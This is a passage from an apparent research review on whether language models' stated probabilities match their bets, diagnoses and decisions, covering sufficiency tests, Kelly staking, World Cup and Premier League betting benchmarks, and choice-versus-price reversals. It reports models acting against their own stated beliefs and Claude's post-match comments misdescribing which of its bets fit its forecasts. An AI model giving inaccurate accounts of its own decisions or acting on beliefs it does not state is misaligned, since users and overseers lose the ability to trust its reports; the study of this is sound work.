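The diagnosis prompt could be more like a bet. It first asks whether the model can decide if the patient is "likely" to have the condition, where answering no counts as deferring, and then asks what the model would decide if it had to. Nothing happens to the patient as a result, and a model that takes "likely" to mean more than 50% could answer without considering the consequences of its decision. Its diagnosis would then be closer to a second, less precise statement of belief than to an action with consequences.

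Yamin and colleagues measured sufficiency in two ways. They first estimated the conditional mutual information between action and outcome, which is zero if the action adds no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. The estimate was clearly above zero for all 16 pairs of model setting and task, so they rejected sufficiency.

To see how much the actions added, they trained a statistical model to predict each patient's true condition, once from the stated probability alone and once from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error. An asterisk marks reductions whose 95% interval lies above zero.

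| Model setting | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6%* | 11.1%* | 5.0% | 30.1%* | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4%* | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 18.4%* | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high | 9.9%* | 6.9%* | 1.9%* | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. For comparison, the invented diagnoses above would reduce the error by 22%. A 5% reduction would correspond to diagnosing 34 of the 60 ill patients (57%) and 46 of the 140 well ones (33%), a weaker pattern that a doctor would still notice.

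The prediction results are also less uniform than the 16 rejections. Only eight of the 16 reductions are clearly above zero, and for DeepSeek R1 on infant crying, adding the action made the predictions worse. The repetitions may explain part of the difference. Five answers about one patient share a single outcome, so a method that treats them as five patients can mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Yamin and colleagues kept each patient's answers together when they trained and tested the prediction models, but they don't describe doing so for the mutual information estimates, so the prediction results are safer to rely on.

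Where the action added no information to the stated probability, that probability may still be a poor summary of what the model knew. The follow-up reports that some models deferred almost every time in some settings. A choice that never varies can't provide any information about the patient, so a model that always defers passes the sufficiency test whatever probabilities it states. This may be why several of the diabetes figures are close to zero. The coding contracts had a similar problem, because a fitted threshold is not very informative for a model that accepts nearly everything.

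The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 pairs were strictly monotonic, and six others, including all four diabetes pairs, had intervals that reached down to zero. The only statistically clear violation was Llama 4 Scout on fever. Its result of −0.011 is tiny, given that the largest possible result is 0.25 if all five groups differ in their choices.

### Noise can look like hidden knowledge

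A model could fail the sufficiency test because it "knows more than it says" or because its stated probabilities are noisy. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's estimates centre on 20% for one patient and 40% for another, but it once states 30% for both. In a separate conversation, it will probably be more likely to diagnose the second patient, who is also more likely to be ill. Rounding the stated probabilities to the nearest 10% would have a similar effect.

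Averaging the five stated probabilities for each patient and rerunning the test would show how much of the failure comes from noise. Yamin and colleagues instead recalibrated the probabilities, and the estimated dependence between action and outcome increased in 15 of the 16 pairs. This isn't surprising, because changing every 30% to 45% leaves the same patients grouped together, and their recalibration method can also merge neighbouring groups, which discards information.

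Smolin and Wilder's version of the test suggests that noise matters. They replaced the stated probability with a belief inferred from all sixteen of a model's answers about a case. At each level of belief, they measured the covariance between decision and outcome, then divided the average by the share of cases in which the event was true. The most capable models scored below 5%, compared with 35% for the invented example. This comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks were different and the inferred belief was based partly on the decision being tested.

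Mentioning the stakes didn't make the stated probabilities more informative. In the follow-up, Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities both with and without telling the models how serious mistakes would be. They compared both sets with diagnoses the models made when told the stakes. In three of the four model settings, the probabilities stated without the stakes better summarized the information behind the diagnoses.

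### What a pass would mean

Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model's preferences, such data can test only sufficiency and monotonicity. If a model's choices satisfy both conditions, an agent could sincerely hold the stated probabilities and make exactly the same choices. A pass therefore shows that the data are consistent with sincere reports, but not that the reports are sincere.

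For example, suppose a model halves every probability it states, so that it acts on a private estimate of 60% but states 30%. Patients with the same private estimate still receive the same stated number, and those with higher estimates still receive higher numbers, so the model passes both tests. A bet at known odds could expose the mismatch, because the model would state 30% and then accept a bet that breaks even at 50%. Because the tests make no assumptions about preferences, they cannot check whether a stated probability is the right size.

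### The same tests on accepted and declined bets

Both tests would work on bets. The experimenter would ask for a probability, offer the bet in a separate context, and wait for the outcome. Among propositions with the same stated probability and the same odds, those the model bets on should come true no more often than those it declines.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 propositions a 30% chance and can bet on each one to gain 4 points or lose 1. It accepts 50 bets, of which 21 win, and declines 50, of which 9 would have won. The bets break even at 20%, so all 50 refusals disagree with the stated 30%. Caution alone doesn't explain this pattern, because a cautious bettor with the same belief about every proposition would decline true and false ones at the same rate, and this model declined false ones more often. The declined bets would have lost 5 points in total, while the accepted ones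 earned 55. The model was right to decline those bets, and its stated probabilities for them should have been lower.

Bets would also improve the monotonicity test, because we know that accepting a bet wins points when the proposition is true. If the model prefers more points to fewer, *d* must therefore be higher for accepting than for declining, and a model that accepted fewer bets as its stated probability rose would fail the test.

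Smolin and Wilder already have the models' stated probabilities and bets at four payoffs, along with the true outcome of every case, so they could repeat their sufficiency test with the stated number in place of the inferred belief. The outcomes of the coding contracts are also known, even for those the models declined, but each model wrote its probability just before deciding. The Metaculus bets would be harder to use because each question had its own market price. The test would have to compare questions with similar prices as well as similar stated probabilities, and 366 questions would leave few in each group.

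### What a finite set of bets can rule out

Economists have developed tests that need neither stated probabilities nor outcomes, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using them on language models. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published one such test in 2015. It applies to an agent that divides a budget between claims on different outcomes at several sets of prices, and it checks whether a single belief and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function could together explain all the choices.

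Suppose a model must spend $100 on two kinds of claim. One pays $1 if a patient has kidney disease, and the other pays $1 if he does not. Buying equal numbers of both guarantees the same payout either way, so a risk-averse buyer buys more of one claim only if it considers that claim underpriced. In the first round, disease claims cost 60 cents and no-disease claims cost 40 cents. The model buys more disease claims, which implies a probability of disease of at least 60%. In the second round, disease claims cost 30 cents and no-disease claims cost 70 cents. The model buys more no-disease claims, which implies a probability of disease of at most 30%, so no single probability fits both choices, however risk-averse the model is.

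If the model had done the reverse, its choices would imply a probability between 30% and 60%. A stated probability of 75% would then be inconsistent with its bets, and risk aversion could not explain the mismatch. Ordinary accept-or-decline bets can't rule out risk aversion, because a risk-averse bettor can decline a large bet that it considers favourable.

An exact test can fail because of one careless choice, so Andrews also proposes a measure of how serious the failure is. The measure is based on how large a difference between payouts, within a round or between rounds, we must ignore before the contradiction disappears. In the inconsistent example, suppose the first purchase pays $110 if the patient has the disease and $85 if he does not, and the second pays $65 and $115. Here we must ignore differences as large as the one between $85 and $115, the two payouts if the patient does not have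 the disease. Since $85 is 74% of $115, the score is 1 − 0.74, or 0.26. The score would be close to zero if both purchases had been nearly balanced.

If a model passes the exact test, no further analysis of the same choices can show it to be irrational in this sense. But many different beliefs may fit a small set of choices, and a belief that fits could be badly wrong. The conclusion also depends on the theory of choice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that under other theories, such as those in which people distort probabilities, the same choices imply different beliefs and preferences. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that ran this kind of test on a language model.

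## Stakes and odds the models choose themselves

Accepting or declining a fixed bet shows only whether a model acts as if its probability is above or below the break-even point. If the model chooses its own stake or odds, a single answer could in theory reveal the probability itself. In practice, these answers are hard to interpret. The models Pal and colleagues tested chose stakes far from the optimal ones, partly for reasons that had little to do with belief. Other experiments of this kind have similar problems.

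### Fair odds on the model's own answers

*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on 187 yes-or-no questions about causation. One question was whether a nurse's mistake caused the premature death of a man who was dying of cancer. These models are now long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

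Each model had to name fair betting odds that its answer was correct. Under the prompt's rules, a person could then either bet a dollar at those odds or force the model to bet a dollar against them. This is close to de Finetti's setup, in which an opponent chooses the side of the bet. The model should name odds that match its probability, such as 4:1 if it is 80% sure or 19:1 if it is 95% sure, because any other odds would give its opponent a favourable bet.

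In separate sessions, the researchers asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answers given odds of 1:1 | Odds for the other answers | Answers given a score of 95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | Some above 1, some below | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22% | All below 1 | 78% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2% | Nearly all above 1 | 86% |

When asked for fair odds in a shorter prompt, GPT-4o gave 1:1 in 81% of cases. Taken literally, these odds mean it gave most of its answers only a 50% chance of being right. Yet it kept 96% of its answers when Pawitan and Holmes then asked it to reconsider. They suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood the question, perhaps because they had told it to be brief.

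GPT-4 Turbo probably wrote its odds the other way round, because if we take them literally, it never rated an answer as more likely right than wrong. Odds of "1:4" can mean one chance of being right for every four of being wrong, which is a probability of 20%. They can also be a bookmaker's odds for a likely event, where the bettor risks 4 to win 1, which implies a probability of 80%.

To compare the models, Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below 1, so that 1:4 became 4:1. When told to think again, GPT-4 Turbo kept 47% of the answers with inverted odds above 2, but only 10% of the others. Its odds were therefore informative about how firmly it would stick to an answer, but reading them literally would have got the direction wrong. However, if a model actually doubts an answer and writes 1:4 to say so, inverting the odds turns that doubt into 80% confidence.

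Even after this correction, the odds mostly had little to do with the confidence scores. GPT-4o gave a score of 95 or more to 87% of the answers with odds above 2:1 and to 30% of the rest. The figures were 80% and 68% for GPT-4 Turbo and 85% and 89% for Mistral, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is lenient because it counts any odds above 2:1 as high, while a score of 95 corresponds to odds of 19:1.

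Asking a model to name fair odds may test its grasp of betting terms rather than its beliefs. A model could state 90%, accept every bet that breaks even below 90%, and still write "1:1" because it associates the word "fair" with even odds. A simple check would be to ask for the fair odds of rolling a six. A model that can't give 5 to 1 against has a problem with odds, whatever it believes about causation. Bets with fixed payoffs avoid this problem because the model only has to accept or decline.

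### Wagers with no probability to compare

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max bet on whether six other models had answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. For each model and question, the bettor predicted whether the answer was correct and had to stake between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, at even odds.

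Each bettor started with a million coins and placed 150 bets in each of four rounds. Its total stake in a round could not exceed its balance. After each round, it was told which predictions were right and how many coins it now had. Each of the three bettors completed three runs, for a total of 5,400 bets.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
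| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were more accurate, and only two of the 170 largest bets lost. This shows that a stake can be a useful extra signal of confidence when a model would otherwise say only yes or no. But the models were never asked for a probability, so the experiment does not test whether stakes agree with verbalized probabilities.

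We can't reliably work out the missing probabilities from the stakes either. At even odds, the Kelly formula stakes a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the bettor's capital, so a stake of 40,000 coins out of a million would imply a probability of 52%, but bets of at least that size were right almost every time. The formula assumes one bet at a time, whereas these models had to spread their coins across 150 bets.

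Stake and accuracy may also be related partly because balances and accuracy both rose over the rounds. The average balance grew from 1 million coins at the start to 4.3 million before the last round, and accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last as the bettors learned which models were weak. A bettor with the average balance that divided its coins equally among its 150 bets in each round would have staked about 6,700 coins per bet in the first round, 10,000 in the second, 17,300 in the third and 28,700 in the fourth. At the average accuracy for each round, its bets of up to 10,000 coins would have been right 77% of the time and its larger ones 86% of the time. These figures are close to the real 76% and 89%, even though this bettor staked the same amount on every question in a round.

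The largest bets are better evidence. They were 98.8% accurate, more than any run in any round, so the bettors must have been picking out safer predictions. Comparing large and small stakes within each round would show how much of the rest of the pattern is real. Todasco could also test agreement by asking for a probability on each prediction in a separate conversation.

### Confidence, edge and stakes at the World Cup

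The 2026 World Cup study, in which Claude often bet against the market, recorded both probabilities and stakes. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) published the data in *wc2026 agents*. The four agents were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. Before each of the 104 matches, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw, and either staked part of a virtual $100 or passed. Each agent gave its probabilities and chose its bet in the same step. It therefore had the same information for both, unlike Pal and colleagues' models, but the two answers were not independent.

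The correlation between an agent's stake and its stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. These correlations alone don't show which agents acted on their beliefs, because a bettor who follows the Kelly rule considers the price as well as their confidence. The Kelly stake is the edge, meaning the stated probability minus the price, divided by one minus the price. Here are four bets by an imaginary bettor who always follows this rule.

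| Stated probability | Price of a $1 payout | Edge | Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30 cents | 15 points | 21% of capital |
| 60% | 52 cents | 8 points | 17% |
| 80% | 78 cents | 2 points | 9% |
| 90% | 90 cents | None | 0 |

This bettor's stakes fall steadily as its confidence rises, because the market has underpriced the less likely outcomes by more. The correlation could just as easily be positive. If every edge were three points, the Kelly stake would be 5% of capital at a price of 40 cents and 15% at 80 cents. We therefore can't learn much about agreement from the correlation between stake and confidence unless we also know the prices. An agent that ignores prices can base its stakes only on confidence, which may partly explain the positive correlation for Gemini, which mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts.

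Claude's correlation is also weak. With 104 matches, a figure of −0.20 is barely distinguishable from zero.

A negative correlation between confidence and stake could arise because the data record an agent's confidence in a match as the highest of its three probabilities, even if it bets on a different outcome. For example, Claude gave Brazil an 85% chance of beating Haiti but staked $15 on a draw, to which it gave 11%. The low stake makes sense for a bet on an unlikely outcome, but it is recorded as a small bet at 85% confidence.

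Claude placed 24 bets in the first 38 matches. Here are five of them, with the Kelly stake for a bettor who has $100. The odds are decimal, so the break-even probability is 1 divided by the odds.

| Claude's bet | Highest of its three probabilities | Probability of the outcome it backed | Break-even probability | Kelly stake | Claude's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama to beat Ghana | 37% | 37% | 31.3% | $8.40 | $20 |
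| South Korea to beat Czechia | 43% | 43% | 39.2% | $6.20 | $30 |
| England to beat Croatia | 56% | 56% | 58.8% | 0 | $35 |
| Senegal to beat France | 63% | 16% | 14.3% | $2.00 | $12 |
| Brazil and Haiti to draw | 85% | 11% | 10.5% | $0.50 | $15 |

Over all 24 bets, Claude's stake had a correlation of −0.37 with its highest probability and 0.77 with the probability of the outcome it backed. A Kelly bettor with the same probabilities, limited to the same 24 bets, would have had a correlation of −0.42 between stake and highest probability, so Claude's negative correlation is not a sign of inconsistency.

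But Claude's stakes did not follow the Kelly criterion. They had a correlation of −0.12 with its claimed edge over the market and −0.14 with the Kelly stakes. Claude staked $20 to $35 when it backed the outcome it thought most likely and $10 to $20 when it backed another, and how favourable the price was made little difference. Its stakes totalled $582, compared with about $32 for the Kelly stakes. The total alone doesn't prove that its stakes disagreed with its stated probabilities, since a risk-neutral bettor would have staked the full $100 on any favourable bet.

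At the recorded odds, 12 of Claude's 24 bets were on outcomes whose stated probability was below the break-even point, so by its own estimates it should have expected to lose money on them. For 11 bets the probability was above that point, and for one it was exactly on it. The clearest case is Australia against Türkiye. Claude staked $25 on Türkiye, which it gave a 43% chance when the bet needed 59% to break even. It gave Australia a 30% chance when a bet on Australia needed only 20%.

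This count depends on which bookmaker's odds we use. Ding and colleagues recorded one set of odds for each match, while the agents found their own by searching. For example, Claude bet on Türkiye to beat Paraguay at a stated probability of 50%. This bet agrees with the forecast at the recorded odds, which break even at 48.8%, but not at the odds Claude later mentioned, which break even at 51.2%. Several of the 12 mismatches are small enough to disappear at slightly better odds. The bets on Türkiye against Australia and on Scotland against Haiti were 16 and 10 points below break-even, and they would also have been unfavourable at the odds Claude quoted in its reasoning.

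Eleven of the 12 mismatches came in the first 22 matches. Claude may have become more careful about prices later, but 38 matches are too few to be sure, and the later bets include several on long shots with very small edges.

A model's decision not to bet can also contradict its forecast. Claude gave Spain an 82% chance of beating Cabo Verde and declined to bet on the match because a bet on Spain needed a 91% chance to break even. This was consistent with its forecast for Spain, but Claude also gave the draw a 13% chance when a bet on it needed only 7% to break even, so betting on the draw had a positive expected return by Claude's own forecast. Checking only the bets a model places would miss such contradictions.

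After each match, the agents learned the score and wrote about whether they would have bet differently. Claude's comments are an unreliable guide to which bets were consistent with its forecasts. It criticized a consistent bet that lost, on a draw between Switzerland and Bosnia and Herzegovina, writing that the bet "actively contradicted my own forecast" because it had thought a Swiss win much more likely. But it had given the draw a 27% chance, and the odds required only 25% to break even. It also praised an inconsistent bet that won. After Scotland's victory, it called its bet on them "the value pick", although it had given them a 53% chance at odds that required 63%.

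Other comments were correct. Claude noted that its 16% probability for Senegal justified a Kelly stake of about $2, not the $12 it had bet. It could therefore work out the right stake, at least after the match.

### When a formula or a program places the bet

Some benchmarks report betting returns for language models even though the models never choose a bet. In Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark where most models' probabilities stayed close to the market's, Yang and colleagues use a fixed rule to turn each forecast into a bet. They put one dollar on whichever side has the higher expected return at the model's stated probability, as a risk-neutral trader would.

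These bets match the stated probabilities by construction, so they can't reveal any disagreement. A model that would refuse every bet, or always back the favourite, gets the same score as one that would follow the rule. GPT-5's average return of 94 cents per dollar reflects how its forecasts compare with market prices, not how it would bet.

In an intermediate case, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had agents bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agents wrote programs that estimated probabilities from past matches, then decided how much to stake. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but in 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly stakes and never used it to bet. In one run, Kimi K2.5 overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything it had on its last bet.

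These stakes did not follow from the agent's calculations, but the probabilities came from a statistical program, and the model might have stated different ones if asked. On the opening day, Claude Opus 4.6's program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, at odds that needed only a 12.5% chance to break even. The agent staked £17 of its £220 on Burnley, a quarter of the Kelly stake for that probability, as its strategy prescribed. In one Burnley match, the model reasoned that its program's apparent edge was implausible but that it should follow the program anyway. The instructions encouraged this by threatening to ban any agent that abandoned a rule-based strategy. A bet placed for this reason can agree with the program's probability but contradict the one the model would state.

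## How often, and in which direction, bets depart from stated probabilities

In published studies, the share of models' bets that disagree with their stated probabilities ranges from almost none to nearly nine in ten. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a threshold on the stated probability predicted nearly every decision about a coding contract. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode made the choice that fitted its stated confidence only 12% of the time when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. The forecasting bets in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) fall between these two results.

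| Study | What the models bet on | Probability and bet in one context? | Could they decline? | Measure | Result | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Forecasting questions, at the crowd's forecast | No | No | Bets on the side that the model's confidence favours | At most 79%; under half for most GPT results | Wrong side of the price |
| Barkan and colleagues | Their own success at coding tasks, at even odds | Yes | Yes | Decisions that the best-fitting threshold predicts | Close to 100% | Too cautious |
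| Smolin and Wilder | Patients, Werewolf players and survey experiments, at four payoffs | No | Yes | Concordance | 0.8–0.95 for the most capable models, much lower for weak ones | Too cautious, mainly in weaker models |
| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnoses, with no stated payoffs | No | Yes, by deferring | Drop in prediction error when the choice is added | 5–15% on average | Not measurable without payoffs |
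| Wang and colleagues | Their own answers to very hard questions, with a penalty of 10 or more | Yes | Yes | Decisions that agree with stated confidence | 12–62% | Too bold |
| Pawitan and Holmes | Their own answers, at odds the model names | No | No | Whether high odds go with high confidence scores | A clear link in one model of three | Unclear |
| Todasco | Other models' answers, at even odds | No probability requested | No | Accuracy by size of stake | 74% for the smallest stakes, 99% for the largest | Not measurable |
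| Ding and colleagues | Football matches, at a bookmaker's odds (Claude's bets only) | Yes | Yes | Bets with a positive expected gain at the stated probability | 11 of 24 | Too bold |

### Why the results don't combine into one rate

Concordance and threshold accuracy have different baselines. If a model's decisions are unrelated to its stated probabilities, its concordance will be about 0.5, but a fitted threshold can still predict 90% of them when the model accepts nearly every bet. So a concordance of 0.9 can be much better evidence of a link than a threshold that predicts 90% of decisions.

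The odds also affect how often bets agree with stated probabilities. Wang and colleagues' models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. At penalties up to 5, where answering breaks even at 83% confidence or less, this mostly agreed with their stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more it often didn't, and agreement fell sharply on the harder tests even though the models' behaviour had hardly changed. An experimenter could therefore get a high or a low rate of agreement from the same models by choosing different penalties.

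The rate of disagreement also doesn't show how large the disagreements are. Wang and colleagues report how far each model's confidence was from the break-even probability, averaged over all decisions, with agreeing decisions counted as zero. Dividing that figure by the share of decisions that disagreed gives the average size of a disagreement. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-4.1-mini's decisions contradicted its confidence 85% of the time, but by only about 7 percentage points on average. GPT-5-nano's did so slightly less often, 81% of the time, but by about 46 points.

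Differences between models don't explain the spread either. GPT models often bet against their own forecasts on the Metaculus questions, but a threshold predicted GPT models' decisions about coding contracts almost perfectly. Part of the difference must come from the experiments themselves.

### Sampling noise

Some disagreement would occur even if a model had one belief about each case and always bet on it correctly, because the probabilities it states can vary between conversations. Suppose the belief behind a bet is 40% and the break-even probability is 33.3%, so the model accepts. If its stated probabilities are normally distributed around 40% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, about 20% of them will fall below 33.3%, which is 0.83 standard deviations under the average, and will therefore disagree with the bet.

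The same amount of noise produces very different rates at other odds.

| Break-even probability | Choice at a belief of 40% | Stated probabilities that recommend the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Accept | 0.6% |
| 33.3% | Accept | 20% |
| 38% | Accept | 40% |
| 50% | Decline | 11% |
| 66.7% | Decline | Under 0.1% |

If the belief behind the bet varies in the same way as the stated probability, disagreement at 33.3% rises to about 32%. If only the stated probability is noisy, averaging four stated probabilities reduces the disagreement to about 5%.

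A standard deviation of 8 points, or 20% of the average in this example, is realistic for some models and much too high for others. When Sun and colleagues had models rate the risk of the same situation repeatedly, the standard deviation averaged 20% of the mean rating for Qwen3-Max, mostly because of one drone-navigation task, but only 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Risk ratings may vary more or less than probabilities, however. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' repeated judgments of one event varied most when their average was in the middle of the range, as people's do. So we should expect bets on uncertain events to be noisier than bets on near-certainties.

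Noise in stated probabilities can easily look like caution, because it need not produce equal numbers of timid and reckless bets. Suppose a model's belief is 30% in 900 cases and 45% in another 100, and every bet breaks even at 33.3%. The model correctly declines the 900 and accepts the 100. With the same 8-point scatter, its stated probability is above 33.3% in about 305 of the cases it declines and below 33.3% in about 7 of those it accepts. It would therefore appear to refuse favourable bets far more often than it accepts unfavourable ones, even though it has no aversion to risk. The imbalance arises because most of the beliefs lie just below the break-even point; if most lay just above it, the same noise would look like boldness.

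Noise probably explains many of the mismatched forecasting bets close to the market price, and perhaps some of the failures of the sufficiency test. It can't explain why GPT models took the wrong side more often than the right one, or why GPT-5-nano's confidence was so far from the break-even point. It also doesn't explain why the weaker models Smolin and Wilder tested had higher thresholds for bets than for equivalent decisions. The researchers compared every wording with the same inferred belief, so noise in the stated probability should have affected all wordings alike.

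### One context or two

The models in Barkan and colleagues' study wrote a probability just before each decision, while those in Pal and colleagues' study bet in a new conversation. This might explain why the results differ.

Pal and colleagues found some evidence that models act more consistently with their confidence when they first state it as a number. In another of their experiments, they told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models stood by them. A consistent model should stand by its answers more often when it is more confident. Asking three open models to end their first answer with a confidence percentage raised the rank correlation between confidence and standing firm by 0.19 on average, when confidence was measured by how often 100 repeated answers agreed. With logit confidence, the increase was only 0.01. Asking the models simply to answer succinctly,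 which added no number, also raised the first correlation by 0.10, so part of the benefit may come from changing the prompt rather than from stating a number.

Stating a probability and betting in the same context is neither necessary nor sufficient for the two to agree. The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested bet consistently with probabilities they had stated in other conversations. Wang and colleagues asked models for confidence and a decision together, and the decisions still did not depend on the stated confidence. Claude chose its football bets in the same step as its probabilities, yet the bets often had a negative expected return by its own estimates.

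Payoffs may also change the stated probability. Psychologists and economists have long worried about the reverse effect in people, that asking about their beliefs changes how they later act. Yamin and colleagues used separate contexts to avoid this. In the study that trained small models to act on their own probabilities, mentioning payoffs shifted the stated probability considerably. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models' stated confidence hardly moved as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and the models didn't adjust their decisions to the penalty either.

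Two conversations can also share reasoning without sharing a stated probability. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write out their reasoning 20 separate times for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked all sixteen of their questions after each version. A model's probability answers and its decisions generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. So some of the disagreement between separate contexts arises because the model thinks the case through twice and reaches different conclusions. A user who reads a forecast in one chat and gives the decision to an agent in another faces this problem, so researchers shouldn't simply remove this source of disagreement from their estimates.

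### Caution about gambles, or about the word "bet"

Caution is consistent with the refused coding contracts and with the high betting thresholds of the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder. Such refusals can be rational when the stakes are large, as in the log-utility example.

Caution does not explain bets on the wrong side of a market price, since a cautious model that has to bet can put one dollar on the side it favours. It also does not explain the failures on the sufficiency test in the diagnosis experiment, because that test allows for risk aversion.

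It is harder to tell whether a model dislikes risk or just dislikes anything called a bet. Smolin and Wilder's wordings could help, because the bets and the error costs are equivalent for a risk-neutral model but not for a risk-averse one. Take a bet that gains 4 or loses 1, with a break-even probability of 20%, and an agent that values each extra point a tenth less than the one before. If losing one point costs this agent 1 unit of value, gaining four points is worth

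0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 3.1 units.

The agent therefore accepts the bet only above 1/(1 + 3.1), or about 24%. In the error-cost wording, failing to screen a sick patient costs four points, and each point lost hurts more than the last:

1 + 1.11 + 1.23 + 1.37 = 4.7 units.

The agent therefore screens whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4.7), or about 17.5%. Risk aversion raises the threshold for betting and lowers it for screening, because declining a bet is safe but failing to screen is not. A dislike of the word "bet" would raise only the betting threshold and leave the screening threshold at 20%. Smolin and Wilder do not try to separate the two explanations.

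If caution is a stable trait, researchers could measure it in one task and correct for it in another. Sun and colleagues found some support for this when they ranked six models by how much risk each took at a given level of perceived danger. Five of the models kept the same order in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which took the most risk with drones and the least in the other two tasks. A correction based on its drone results would have been wrong for those tasks. A stable order also doesn't establish that the same size of correction would work in every task.

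### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

An experimenter can infer a model's probability from whether it accepts a bet or from the price it puts on one. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the two methods can give conflicting results in people, who often choose the safer of two gambles but set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles. In each pair, one gamble was likely to win a modest amount and the other was less likely to win a larger amount. In separate calls, each model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each, answering every question ten times.

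The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices favour different gambles. If *c* is the share of choices for the safer gamble and *v* is the share of price comparisons that favour it, with ties counted as half, the rate is

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 70% of the time but prices it higher only 40% of the time. If we pair its choices and price comparisons at random, 54% of the pairs will conflict on average (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Some of this conflict could be noise, since the model's answers to each question vary. But at least 30% of the pairs must conflict however we match them, because the model favours the safer gamble in 70% of its choices and only 40% of its price comparisons.

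Even at the models' highest reasoning settings, choices and prices conflicted in an average of 30.7% of pairs, and 27.1% was unavoidable in this sense. In 25.4% of pairs, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, while the opposite happened in only 5.3%. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could compare gambles in general. One possible explanation for the imbalance is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price in dollars draws attention to the prize.

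The prompts gave the models the probabilities, so these conflicts can't come from uncertainty about how likely each gamble was to win. That is a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from prices. Suppose one gamble has an 80% chance of paying $5 and another has a 20% chance of paying $20, so both are worth $4 on average. A model chooses the first but would sell it for $4 and the second for $5. An observer who didn't know the second gamble's probability and assumed that the model was risk-neutral would infer 25% from the price ($5/$20), but at most 20% from the choice, which implies that the gamble is worth no more than $4. The observer might conclude that the model had two beliefs about the probability, when it had used the same given probability differently in choosing and pricing.

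Keeping the payout fixed should reduce the problem. Every Yes share in a prediction market pays $1, so a model that overweights the payout would probably misprice different shares in a similar way. Its prices might still be too high or too low overall. Asking the model to price a few tickets with known probabilities, such as one that pays $1 if a die lands on six, would show by how much.

This effect could contribute to the poor match between odds and confidence scores in Pawitan and Holmes's experiment, where the models had to name odds. It doesn't explain why the coding contracts and the penalty experiment gave opposite results, because both required a choice.

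Consistency in one kind of decision is weak evidence of consistency in another. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were often inconsistent when they bet on forecasts. But when a user challenged their answers, their tendency to keep those answers tracked their logit confidence more closely than any other model's in Pal and colleagues' study, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation was 0.44. When the models could call a search tool instead of answering, most searched more often at low confidence, but Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relation to whether it searched.

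### Too cautious or too bold

In the coding contracts and the bets at four payoffs, models that departed from risk-neutral choices tended to refuse too much. Wang and colleagues (January 2026) found the opposite in ten models, which kept answering under penalties at which their own stated confidence favoured abstaining. Risk aversion can't be the cause, because it would have made them abstain more often than a risk-neutral agent. The models' confidence was still useful for deciding when to answer. When Wang and colleagues applied the break-even rule to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, its average score on *Humanity's Last Exam*, divided by one plus the penalty, rose from the −0.69 it got by deciding for itself to almost zero, about what it would have scored by never answering.

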